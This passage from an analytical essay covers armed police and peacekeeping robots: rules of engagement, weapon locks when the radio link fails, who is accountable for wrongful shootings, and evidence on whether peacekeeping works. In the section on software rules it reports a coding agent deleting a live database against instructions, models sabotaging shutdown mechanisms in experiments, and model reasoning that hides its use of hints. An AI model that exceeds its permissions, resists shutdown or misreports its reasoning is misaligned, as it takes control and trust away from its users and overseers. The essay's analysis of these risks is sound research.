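Replacing the four soldiers with a robot changes the answer, even though the car and the evidence about it are the same. But the blast could reach people beyond the barrier. If the car could drive past the robot and blow up in a crowd of 20, the threshold would fall to 1/11. The operator therefore needs to consider how many people an explosion could reach, wherever the robot is.

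The Iraq logs give a very rough estimate of p. Of the insurgents and civilians who died in these incidents, about 15% were insurgents. That is well below the threshold for four soldiers but above the threshold for a crowd of 20. The figure counts people rather than cars, so a family of seven counts seven times as much as a lone bomber. It also leaves out bombers who blew themselves up before anyone could shoot them, and it depends on soldiers' reports of which of the dead were insurgents.

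The formula leaves out several other things:

- Shots do not always stop a car. If they stop only half of all attacks, the threshold for four soldiers rises from 1/3 to 1/2.
- It treats the decision as now or never. A robot 300 metres in front of the barrier would give the guards about 15 more seconds at the speed of the Ramadi car, and they could use them to find out more.
- It ignores what happens afterwards. A mistaken shooting may bring the insurgents new recruits, and attackers may learn to exploit a guard that never fires.
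- It ignores the attacker's life, which police must take into account.

Shooting may be unlawful even when the threshold is met. At a probability just over 1/3, nearly two out of three cars that the soldiers fired on would be harmless, and a soldier who thinks a car is probably harmless can hardly claim to reasonably believe that it is attacking. Law-enforcement rules also require that the threat be imminent and that force be a last resort. A car that is certain to be used in a bombing next week would pass the threshold, but police would have to arrest the driver. The formula is best used to rule force out, because it is very hard to see how firing could be necessary if it would not even save lives on average.

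### Redrafting the rules

The table compares rules for soldiers, based on the Sanremo handbook and the Sudan card, with possible draft rules for robots at the same barrier. The last column follows Brehm's view that a person must be actively engaged in every use of force outside combat.

| Situation | Soldiers | Remotely operated robot | Robot acting by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the guard | May use necessary and proportionate force | Retreats or accepts destruction | The same |
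| Someone attacks other people | May defend the groups named in the rules | Operator may do the same | Sounds an alarm, gets in the way, calls an operator |
| Someone ignores a warning | May treat this as a sign of hostile intent | Operator tries another kind of warning | Does the same and calls an operator |
| It is unclear what someone is doing | Use their best judgement | Operator waits, moves closer or asks | Waits and calls an operator |
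| Radio contact fails | Carry on under the same rules | Locks its weapon | Locks its weapon |
| Someone must authorise lethal force | Commander on the scene, or the soldier if there is no time | Commander, or the operator if there is no time | Never authorises it itself |

The College of Policing's *Armed deployment* (2013) tells British commanders to consider waiting before they choose any other option. The main question is whether a delay would put anyone at more risk. It often would for soldiers at a barrier, because they are in danger themselves. If only a robot is there, the operator can usually wait until a car has hit it. Soldiers may also use force if other ways of defending themselves are unavailable or would not work. When only a robot is under attack, its operator always has the alternative of letting it be destroyed.

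**Warning people.** Chiarelli complained that his soldiers, most of whom could not speak Arabic, shouted at drivers. A robot could play a clear message in several languages, put up a lit sign and lower a barrier without firing a warning shot. People may still misunderstand it. Zhu and colleagues note that when a man steps back from a fight, everyone knows he is giving up, but people have no such shared understanding of what robots do. In one experiment they cite, people trusted a robot more if it approached quickly, but a person more if he approached slowly. Before relying on a warning, designers should therefore test it on local people, including some who are old, deaf or frightened.

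**Recognising compliance.** A driver who brakes late or swerves off the road is complying. The rules should require the operator to stop escalating as soon as the danger starts to fall, even if the person has not done exactly what he was told. If someone does not respond at all, the operator should first assume that he has not understood. That assumption is too dangerous for soldiers who could be killed within five seconds, but an operator can make it when a robot is standing by itself because no soldiers are at risk.

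**Losing the link.** Buildings, faults and deliberate jamming can all cut a robot's radio link. A camera drone can return to base or land, but an armed robot also needs a rule for its weapon. If it could start firing by itself when the link failed, anyone with a jammer could turn a remotely operated robot into an autonomous weapon system. A 2012 US Defense Department directive addressed part of this problem by requiring that unmanned weapons that depend on an operator's choice of target be designed not to select and engage new targets by themselves if communications fail.

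The safer rule for police and peacekeepers is that the robot's weapon locks when the link fails. The robot should then announce that it has lost contact and move out of the way, so that it does not block an ambulance. An attacker could jam the link to disarm the robot, so a mission that relies on one to protect people should connect it by cable where possible and keep armed guards close by.

A poor link can be more dangerous than none, because the operator may not realise that his picture is out of date. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour moves about 36 metres during a two-second delay. The weapon should lock whenever the delay passes a fixed limit.

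**Handing over to a person.** A robot that patrols by itself should call an operator whenever someone speaks to it, appears hurt, has a weapon or does something its designers did not test for. It has to call early, because an operator who gets control two seconds before a collision has no time to understand what is going on. The College of Policing asks commanders to review their strategy when command changes hands. To do the same, a robot's operator would need a summary of what the robot saw, which warnings it gave and how the person reacted.

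**Authorising force.** The Sudan card generally left the decision to the commander on the scene. With a remotely operated robot, it is not obvious who that is. The operator may have the best view, while the commander may know, for example, that a negotiator has just got the person talking. A sensible rule would let the operator fire alone only to stop someone who is about to kill, and would otherwise require the commander to watch the same live video and agree. Requiring agreement slows the decision, and the commander may simply defer to the operator. But if the person threatens only the robot, both have time to consider whether to fire.

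### Two objections to a robot that never defends itself

People could block, steal or wreck a robot that never defends itself. Peacekeepers have had similar trouble. Dorn and Langille note that armed groups took UN troops hostage without a fight in Bosnia, Sierra Leone and the Golan Heights, and that some contingents handed over their weapons rather than fight for them. Local people often wondered why well-armed peacekeepers used their weapons so rarely. They might have even less respect for a robot that let people push it over.

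In a city with working police, a robot can film whoever damages it, and officers can arrest them later, as they would for breaking a shop window. A mission in a country without working courts cannot count on such arrests. It would need physical protection, such as a heavy machine behind a ditch, or soldiers who could come to defend the robot.

The objection is strongest when other people depend on the robot. Suppose a robot guards the only gate of a refugee camp, and armed men start to destroy it to get in and kill the residents. Attacking the robot is then the first stage of attacking the camp, and an operator may use force to protect the residents. Commanders could abuse this argument by claiming that everybody's safety depends on every robot, so the rules should require the operator to state who is in danger and why the attack on them is imminent.

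The second objection is that police may use force more often when it no longer puts officers at risk. Haiti's police have used explosive drones heavily, which fits this worry. But nobody knows what they would have done without drones. They might have sent more officers into street battles.

This problem may appear first with less-lethal weapons. A robot operator who can pepper-spray a drunk man by pressing a button has less reason to keep talking to him than an officer who has to get within arm's reach. A police force could check for this by comparing how often officers and operators use force in similar incidents. Counting only injuries per use of force could miss a rise in the number of people sprayed.

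### Is a rule in software a rule obeyed?

Soldiers do not always follow their rules. In September 2005 two American soldiers followed the proper escalation steps and then fired about 100 bullets each into a car. The Army found that they had broken the rules of engagement and paid the relatives $10,000. Investigators could be lenient. In one file among the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, an officer found that a fatal shooting was within the rules, although a handwritten note on the same page reads "Proper escalation of force not used."

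Software can follow some rules more reliably than people can. Engineers can wire a gun so that it cannot fire without a signal from the operator, and fear or anger cannot override that restriction. This works because a circuit can detect the signal. A rule about imminent threats is only as reliable as the robot's perception, as with Arkin's ethical governor, because no circuit can detect whether a threat is imminent.

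Developers often give modern AI models rules in ordinary language, which influence what a model does but do not guarantee it. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep development and live databases apart, a safeguard that does not depend on the model following instructions.

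Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found similar behaviour in the experiments reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave AI models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in some cases despite instructions not to interfere with it. The rate of sabotage varied greatly with the model and the wording, and reached 97% in some cases. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

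Much of this evidence does not apply to the robots that police use today. Software agents can write and run their own commands, which gives them many ways to get around a rule. A bomb-disposal robot that moves only when somebody pushes a joystick cannot do this, and neither can a sentry gun with a fixed program, although the gun can still misidentify people. The experiments were also artificial, and newer models may behave differently.

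The evidence matters more for robots that use a general AI model to plan what they do. Such a robot might treat a rule about retreating as one consideration among several, and keep guarding the gate because that is its task. If it kills someone, the harm cannot be undone, whereas a deleted database can often be restored from a backup. Builders of such armed robots should keep the weapon lock and the off switch on separate hardware that the model cannot alter.

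Testing can show how often a robot breaks its rules, but showing that it almost never does takes many tests. If a robot obeys in all of 300 realistic trials, its makers can be 95% confident only that it would disobey less than about 1% of the time. A 1% rate would mean about 140 violations in as many incidents as the Iraq logs record.

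## Who answers when a robot wrongly harms someone?

If a robot breaks its rules and kills a man who threatened nobody, his family will want someone to answer for it. A court can try a police officer or a soldier, but there is no point in trying a robot. Some philosophers argue that if an autonomous weapon system chose the target by itself, nobody else can fairly take the blame either, and they call this a responsibility gap. A remotely operated robot, by contrast, always has an operator, although he may be able to share the blame or pass it on.

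### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument covers all machines that learn, and it has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer answers if the machine does not work as specified. If it does, the operator answers, because the manual told him what to expect.
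3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither therefore has enough control to deserve the blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. He thought people would not give up such machines, so law and morality would have to adapt.

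The third step is the easiest to avoid with weapons, because a police force could freeze a robot's software before using it. The robot still would not be fully predictable because, as Matthias points out, nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so its makers can only find out what it does by testing it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war and reached a stricter conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. His moral premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Killing people without anyone answering for it, he says, treats them like vermin. He then considers who might answer:

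- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. The more it makes its own choices, the less they control it, much as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home.
- **The commander** answers for a shell that lands off target. But if a weapon really selects its own targets, punishing him means punishing him for a choice he did not make.
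- **The machine** cannot be punished, because punishment requires someone who can suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to be held responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

He accepts that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because battles will become too fast for human decisions. Police and peacekeepers, who can often wait, have less reason to drop it.

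### Can the commander answer for the machine?

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) rejects Sparrow's view of the commander, arguing that he can be blamed for the weapon's mistakes because he could have chosen not to activate it and could foresee that it might make them. This is convincing if he sends a robot with a known fault into a crowded market, but less so if the robot has worked well for years. Drivers can foresee that driving might kill someone, but we normally blame them for a death only if they drove badly.

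The commander's guilt would then depend on whether he was careless. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, describes two such arguments. Sebastian Köhler compares AI systems to police dogs. A handler who neglects precautions is to blame for what the dog does, but if he took proper care, a bite may be an accident. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use the example of a bridge. The engineers are responsible if it collapses under a load it should have carried, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses in a storm so rare that it was reasonable not to build for it.

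Somebody would have to decide in advance how reliable a police robot needs to be. That means accepting some number of wrongful shootings, and few police chiefs would want to announce that number. Sparrow could also object that a robot, unlike a bridge, selects its victims.

Carelessness is often not enough for a war crime. Crootof (2016) explains in *War torts* that the law generally requires a person to have acted wilfully, meaning with intent or recklessness. She expects autonomous weapons to cause serious violations without anyone having acted wilfully, and thinks nobody should be criminally liable in those cases. Police face stricter rules in many countries, where a grossly negligent killing is a crime under ordinary law.

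A commander might answer for the harm under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if he knew, or should have known, that forces under his control were committing crimes.

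A commander's duty to prevent crimes is hard to apply to robots. A robot cannot form the intent that makes a killing a crime, so there may be no crime to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a machine acting at high speed may give the commander no warning. That excuse is weaker if the commander keeps the same software in use after a first wrongful shooting, because the shooting was a warning.

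*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that courts should recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders can be liable for them. This could remove the first difficulty, but prosecutors would still have to show that the commander had some reason to expect the harm.

### Is the gap a choice?

A state can pay for a wrongful killing even if no individual is guilty. Crootof proposes a law of "war torts", under which states would be responsible for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, even if it complicates individual guilt. If the state were responsible, a family could receive compensation without proving what a programmer knew. But taxpayers would bear the cost, and this would not satisfy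 Sparrow's demand that a person answer for the decision.

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argues that an accountability gap for robots matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers. For example, a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian car for an enemy vehicle commits no war crime. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing gap is not inevitable and exists partly because the law focuses on intended harm and governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm. She expects the law to shift towards punishing people who fail to supervise an autonomous weapon or who knowingly take risks with it.

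Bo is right that legislators can close much of the legal gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that states in the UN talks on conventional weapons have already agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. A parliament could go further and require a named officer to answer for every robot. Some philosophers suggest that officers could agree to this in advance. But neither a law nor an officer's prior agreement makes him deserve punishment if he did everything he reasonably could. The remaining moral gap is therefore small, covering killings by a carefully tested and supervised machine that made an error nobody could have expected.

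### Pilot, commander and vendor

The person who fires a remotely operated robot's weapon is not always the right person to blame. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who drives a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody would hold the technician responsible. A police pilot whose video froze just before he fired could offer a similar excuse.

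The pilot could also say his commander told him the suspect was armed. The commander could say he relied on the pilot's description, and both could blame the vendor's software for marking a phone as a gun. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of military strikes in which "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible".

An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, and the Defense Department punished nobody. Investigators could identify everyone involved, so this was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Oimann also distinguishes such gaps from cases where many people contribute to a harm, in which the organisation can still be responsible as a group.

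The person nearest the machine can instead take all the blame. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which investigators kept focusing on pilots even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been careless, but Uber had designed a system that did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

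Human Rights Watch also sees legal obstacles to suing programmers and developers. In the United States, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects makers of military equipment from many claims about the equipment's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew of.

### A shooting at a police barrier

Suppose a man walks up to a police barrier in an American city. An officer orders him to stop, the man reaches into his jacket for his identity card, and the officer shoots him dead. Prosecutors would ask whether the officer reasonably believed he was about to be attacked. An operator who fired through a robot would lack that defence unless he reasonably believed other people were in danger.

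If the robot fired by itself, prosecutors would have to look at whoever deployed it. They might have a case against a police chief who used the robot after reading a report that it often mistook wallets for guns. Without such evidence, a conviction would be unlikely.

The family could also sue. A federal law of 1871 lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights, but since *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982) officials have had broad qualified immunity. They do not have to pay damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known about it. Courts often look for an earlier case with similar facts to decide whether the right was clearly established.

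Qualified immunity favours officers who use new technology, because it depends on earlier cases and few of those involve robots. An operator could argue that no court had ruled on when he may use a robot to shoot someone. The victim's family could answer that *Tennessee v. Garner* clearly forbids shooting someone who poses no threat, whether or not the officer uses a robot.

Qualified immunity stops fewer lawsuits than people often assume. The law professor Joanna Schwartz (2017) studied 1,183 suits against police in five federal court districts. The defence led to dismissal in only 3.9% of the suits in which officers could raise it, although it may also have discouraged people from suing. In an earlier study, she found that governments paid 99.98% of the money that people recovered from police in civil rights cases, so replacing officers with robots would hardly change who pays.

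An autonomous robot could make it easier to sue the city. Cities have no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) a victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. When an officer wrongly shoots someone, the city can argue that the officer ignored its policy, but that would be harder to argue about a robot that fired as its settings allowed.

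The family would still have to show that the shooting was an unconstitutional seizure. *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) might help them. In that case, a fleeing driver died when he crashed into a lorry that police had used to block the road. The Supreme Court held that police seize a person if he is stopped by the thing they put in place to stop him. A robot placed at a barrier to stop attackers might meet that test, but a shooting caused by an electrical fault probably would not.

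The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, wants a moratorium on police robots that use force, partly because the law already shields officers from liability. It suggests that a task force could propose removing immunity when reckless or negligent use of such a robot injures someone.

The Dallas bombing left these questions open. It was clear who had authorised the killing, because the police chief, David Brown, said publicly that he had approved the plan and would do the same again. He said his only guidance on the explosive was not to bring the building down. The grand jury that declined to charge the officers in January 2018 met in secret, as grand juries do, and did not have to give reasons. No court is known to have ruled on whether police may kill in this way. If another department copied Dallas and wrongly killed someone, the family could not cite a ruling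 from the Dallas case against a claim of immunity.

### The same shooting at a UN base

Now suppose the man is shot at the gate of a UN base. White notes that soldiers, police and private contractors in a mission generally have different kinds of immunity from local courts. Under the UN's model agreement with host countries, only a soldier's home country may prosecute him. UN police officers are immune for what they do as part of their job, unless the Secretary-General waives the immunity. Contractors may have little or no immunity, depending on their contract and the agreement with the host.

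The UN cannot try a peacekeeper itself. In July 2022, peacekeepers returning from leave opened fire at a border post in Kasindi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, killing at least two people. The mission detained suspects and contacted their home country so it could begin legal proceedings.

If a soldier at the base operates the robot, the question of who can prosecute him doesn't change. If he operates it from a barracks at home, his own country can clearly prosecute him, but the agreement might not protect him from the host's courts, since he may not count as a member of the mission. The host could claim jurisdiction because the man died on its territory, but it would have to get the operator extradited. If a company employee in a third country fired, three countries might claim jurisdiction, but it's possible that none would prosecute.

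If the robot fired by itself, there is no soldier for the agreement to cover. A prosecutor would first have to find a person to charge. That might be a contingent commander, whom only his own country can try, a UN official with immunity, or an engineer abroad.

The family could not sue the UN either, because a 1946 convention makes it immune from legal process unless it waives its immunity. An American appeals court upheld this immunity in 2016 in a case about the cholera that peacekeepers had brought to Haiti, which killed about 10,000 people. The UN can pay claims through its own procedures, but since 1998 it has generally limited compensation for a death to $50,000.

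Families have had more success against countries that send troops. Relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica sued the Netherlands, which argued that its battalion had been under UN command. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for the deaths of three men whom the battalion had made leave its compound. The test was who had effective control over that conduct, and the court found that the Dutch government did because it was closely involved in the evacuation after the town fell. The court also accepted that a state and the UN can both be responsible for the same act.

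In 2019 the court held the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 other men who had been in the compound. It set the state's share of the damages at 10%, its estimate of the men's chance of surviving if they had been allowed to stay. The court had upheld the UN's own immunity in 2012.

For a robot, effective control would depend on who chose its settings, who could stop it, and who actually gave the orders that day. If a national contingent ran the robot and its government intervened in the decision, relatives could bring a claim like the one that won some compensation for the Srebrenica relatives. If the UN leased the robot from a company and ran it itself, there might be no state to sue.

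### The same shooting under occupation

An occupying state has fewer ways to avoid responsibility for the shooting. Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land war makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. If a robot shot the man, the state would still be responsible for the people who deployed it. But courts in several countries have refused to let individuals claim compensation under this article, so a family may depend on its own government to press the case.

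Soldiers usually answer to their own army's courts. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so a commander who ignored the instructions for an autonomous robot could be convicted without having intended to hurt anyone. The penalty would be much lighter than the penalty for murder.

The state must also investigate. In April 2004 a Dutch lieutenant in Iraq fired 28 rounds at a car that had driven through a checkpoint, and a passenger, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2014 that the Netherlands had jurisdiction because its troops exercised authority over people passing through the checkpoint, even though it was not formally an occupying power. The case was about the investigation, which the Court found inadequate because the authorities had lost metal fragments from the body, withheld witness statements from the judges, and done too little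 to stop the lieutenant from discussing the shooting with others before he was questioned. After a robot shooting, the equivalent failures would be losing the sensor data or letting the vendor examine the machine alone.

Contractors are harder to bring to justice. In 2007 guards from Blackwater, the company that Erik Prince founded before Vectus Global, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed at least 14 civilians. The occupation authorities had given contractors immunity from Iraqi courts for work under their contracts. An American jury convicted four guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. If a company operated an occupying army's robots from abroad, distance would protect its staff, and so would immunity like that given to contractors in Iraq.

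### How often do people answer for what they do?

These procedures seldom lead to punishment, even when a human fired the shot. The figures below come from the criminologist Philip Stinson, who tracks arrests of American police officers; a 2006 Washington Post investigation; Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group that represents Palestinians; and a 2017 Associated Press investigation.

| Personnel | Cases | Outcome | Counted by |
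|---|---|---|---|
| American police, 2005 to mid-2020 | About 1,000 fatal shootings a year, lawful and unlawful | 110 officers charged with murder or manslaughter; 42 convicted, often of lesser offences | Stinson (charges and convictions) |
| American troops in Iraq, 2003 to early 2006 | 20 Iraqi deaths that led to formal accusations | 39 accused, 26 of them charged with homicide; 12 of the 26 went to prison | Washington Post |
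| Israeli soldiers, 2017–2021 | 1,260 complaints of offences against Palestinians | 11 indictments | Yesh Din |
| Sri Lankan peacekeepers in Haiti, 2004–2007 | 134 implicated in sexual abuse of children | 114 sent home; none imprisoned | Associated Press |

None of these rows shows what share of wrongful shootings led to punishment, because nobody knows how many shootings were wrongful. Many of the American police shootings were lawful, some complaints against soldiers may have been unfounded, and the peacekeeping row is not about shootings at all. But the gap between deaths and accusations in Iraq is hard to explain away. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted more than 300 civilians killed at checkpoints and around convoys in 2004 and 2005 alone, but formal accusations over the whole period concerned only 20 deaths of any kind.

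By Heller's test, a robot could leave most families no worse off in court than they are now, but this is a poor argument for robots. Prosecutors can charge more officers and juries can convict them, whereas a more determined prosecutor makes no difference if no individual did anything blameworthy. The few convictions may also put pressure on other officers, and a robot's commander will feel that pressure only if he too can lose his job or his freedom.

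### Do recordings make robots easier to hold to account?

Dan Saxon, whose argument Oimann discusses, thinks recordings from autonomous drones may eventually make individual crimes easier to prove. The Uruzgan strike supports his view, at least for remotely operated drones. The crew's conversations were recorded, so investigators could establish who had played down the reports of children. Six officers in Afghanistan received reprimands. After a shooting by soldiers on foot, investigators often have only the soldiers' own accounts.

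A recording helps only if somebody keeps it and outsiders can see it. The New York police keep none of their robots' video, whereas California generally requires police to release video of shootings within 45 days, unless doing so would interfere with an investigation. In Chicago, police reports said that 17-year-old Laquan McDonald had threatened officers with a knife before one of them shot him in 2014, but a dashboard camera showed him walking away. The city released the video only after a judge ordered it to, 13 months after his death, and prosecutors charged the officer the same day. The officer was later convicted of murder.

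Armies can be even more secretive. In a 2013 report reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Heyns warned that governments can relatively easily withhold details of drone targeting from the public. A vendor may also store the data and treat its software as a trade secret. If the police, the army or the vendor is the likely defendant, it should not hold the only copy of the data.

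Even complete records may not explain an autonomous robot's decision. After the Uber crash, investigators could see that the car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, and classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. This helped them identify faults in the design. Investigators might similarly learn from a log that a robot at a barrier labelled an identity card a gun with 93% confidence, but not what in the picture led it to do so.

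A robot's own explanation of its actions would not settle the matter. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models' written reasoning disclosed their use of hints placed in the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the model had used it. Newer models' explanations may be more complete, but a court would need some way to check them. Police officers also give unreliable accounts of why they fired.

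Oimann argues, against Saxon, that finding the cause of a death does not settle who is morally responsible for it. Investigators might learn from a log that a robot mistook a card for a gun and still not know whether anyone was at fault. But a log can also contain evidence about fault, such as records that the same robot had raised 40 false alarms that month and that its commander had received a report of each one.

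Investigators can also rerun the robot's software on the same sensor data, which they could not do with a person. They can then change one detail, such as the man's skin colour or the lighting, and see whether the robot would still fire. This requires the exact version that was running at the time. If the robot learns as it works, or the vendor installs an update, that version may soon be lost unless somebody has saved a copy.

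## Can peacekeeping work without people on the ground?

A peacekeeping mission made up only of machines would record what it did, and no soldier would die serving in it. Whether it would keep the peace depends on why human peacekeepers succeed when they do. Drones could take over much of the work if peacekeepers succeed mainly by watching, but much less if armed groups hold back because of the people they have to deal with. Researchers know more about how far violence falls when peacekeepers arrive than about why.

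### How much violence do peacekeepers prevent?

The best-known estimates come from the political scientists Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon. Their 2013 paper, *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared the number of UN personnel in African civil wars each month from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians whom governments and rebels deliberately killed. Fighters killed fewer civilians when the UN had more troops and police in the country, and far fewer when it had several thousand troops and several hundred police.

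Blocq (2014) points out in *The Effectiveness of Peacekeeping during Civil War* that, on these figures, police were more than ten times as effective as troops at reducing violence against civilians. He wonders whether this is because the killings happen, or get reported, mostly in the towns where UN police work. The study also found that civilians fared worse when the UN sent more military observers, who are unarmed.

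A second study by Hultman, Kathman and Shannon looked at deaths in battle between 1992 and 2011. Their *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars* reports that fighting between a government and one rebel group killed an average of almost 22 people a month with no UN troops present, and about six with 10,000 troops. A typical war with a UN mission had about five active rebel groups, so this could mean about 80 fewer deaths a month across the whole war. Extra police and observers brought no similar reduction. The researchers think this is because troops often stand between the two sides, while police usually work behind the front line.

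The UN does not choose at random where to send peacekeepers. These studies will underestimate what peacekeepers achieve if the UN sends them to the worst wars, and overestimate it if the UN sends them where the fighters are already tired of fighting and peace would have come anyway. Matthew Kocher re-analysed the data on civilian killings in 2014 and found little evidence that peacekeepers had reduced them, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. Hultman and her colleagues published a reply the next year.

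Simple before-and-after comparisons look worse for the UN. Africa Portal's *Do peacekeepers bring peace?* averaged deaths across ten large African missions and found that deaths rose after the peacekeepers arrived and fell only after three years. Missions often arrive while a war is escalating, so this cannot show that peacekeepers made things worse without a comparison to similar wars that had no mission. The finding is still a reason not to judge any new kind of mission, with or without machines, by its first year.

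*Deploying to Protect* (2019) points out that country-wide figures also make it hard to connect a fall in deaths to anything the peacekeepers did, because the killing may have stopped in a province that had no peacekeepers. *Protection through Presence* (Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson, 2019) therefore looked at where in each country the UN had stationed its troops. It found that rebels killed fewer civilians near peacekeepers, but that peacekeepers struggled to stop killings by government forces. Some country-wide research does find less government violence where missions are larger, so the effect on government forces remains unsettled.

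Most specialists think that peacekeeping usually works. UN News' *Does UN Peacekeeping work?* (2022) cites 16 peer-reviewed studies and quotes Lise Howard of Georgetown University, who reached the same conclusion. The UN has an interest in that answer. Howard also co-wrote the main academic review, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020), so the two sources are not independent. Walter, Howard and Fortna ask researchers to stop debating whether peacekeeping works and find out how, when and why it does. Anyone who wants to replace peacekeepers with machines needs the same information.

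### What do peacekeepers do that a machine could not?

Two armies that have agreed to stop fighting may each fear that the other will break the agreement. Peacekeepers stationed between them can report who moved first, and an attacker would have to go through them. Cameras and drones can also report movements, often better than a soldier with binoculars, and a heavy robot could block a road.

Information alone can sustain a ceasefire only if both sides want it to hold. In eastern Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used patrols, drones and fixed cameras, and recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. The monitors were unarmed and had no mandate to stop anyone, and neither side had much to fear from having another violation listed in a daily report.

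An armed group may decide not to attack because peacekeepers might shoot its members or identify them. A camera drone can pose only the threat of identification, which works best against people who care about sanctions, trials or their reputation. A remotely operated armed drone could pose both threats.

The finding about observers suggests that watching may not be enough. One possible explanation is that armed groups see observers as a sign that the UN will not intervene. Another is that the UN sends observers to places where violence is already about to rise. If the first explanation is right, a mission that sent only camera drones would have the same problem. Blocq notes that observers appeared to increase battlefield deaths in some analyses and reduce them in others.

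Much of the violence in civil wars grows out of disputes over land, cattle or local power, and a peacekeeper who knows the people involved may be able to settle a dispute before anyone is killed. But Séverine Autesserre, who spent more than a year doing research in the Congo, found that many peacekeepers move from one mission to the next, live apart from local people and often misunderstand the conflicts around them. A robot with a loudspeaker and a good interpreter might do as well as a soldier who never leaves his armoured car, but it would be a poor substitute for someone whom both sides have known for months.

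Unarmed civilian groups rely almost entirely on such relationships. Organisations such as Nonviolent Peaceforce and Peace Brigades International accompany people who are in danger and talk to everyone involved, including the armed groups. Peace Science Digest's *The Unintended Consequences of “Robust” UN Peace Operations* recommends this approach and cites the groups' work in Guatemala, Sri Lanka and South Sudan. The evidence consists mostly of individual cases, so nobody can say how many lives the approach saves. If it does work, part of the protection comes from human company, which would be harder for a robot to provide than armed force.

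It also matters whom the peacekeepers represent. In an experiment in Mali, the political scientist William Nomikos found that the prospect of enforcement by UN peacekeepers made people more willing to cooperate with members of another ethnic group, but the prospect of enforcement by French soldiers did not. He attributes the difference to whether people saw the enforcers as impartial. People would probably also ask who owned a robot, and a UN flag on its side might not persuade them that it was impartial if a foreign company operated it.

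A government that puts its own soldiers in danger shows that it cares about the outcome, and it may send more if they are attacked. A government that sends a robot risks only money, so an armed group can infer much less about how that government would respond to an attack.

But this signal can fail badly. In April 1994, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent just as the genocide was beginning. The killers had correctly guessed that casualties would make the foreigners leave. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) also doubts that small forces deter attacks just because an attacker would have to kill some of them. A mission that lost ten robots would be under less pressure to go home because no one would have died. Using machines might therefore signal less commitment at first but make it easier for a mission to stay.

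### Drones over eastern Congo

The UN has used surveillance drones since at least 2006, but they first became a regular part of a mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The mission there, MONUSCO, launched its first unarmed drone from Goma in December 2013. It had wanted drones partly because the M23 rebel group had captured Goma a year earlier while peacekeepers stood by. M23 surrendered to the Congolese army and the UN's Force Intervention Brigade before the drones flew, so the drones did not contribute to its defeat.

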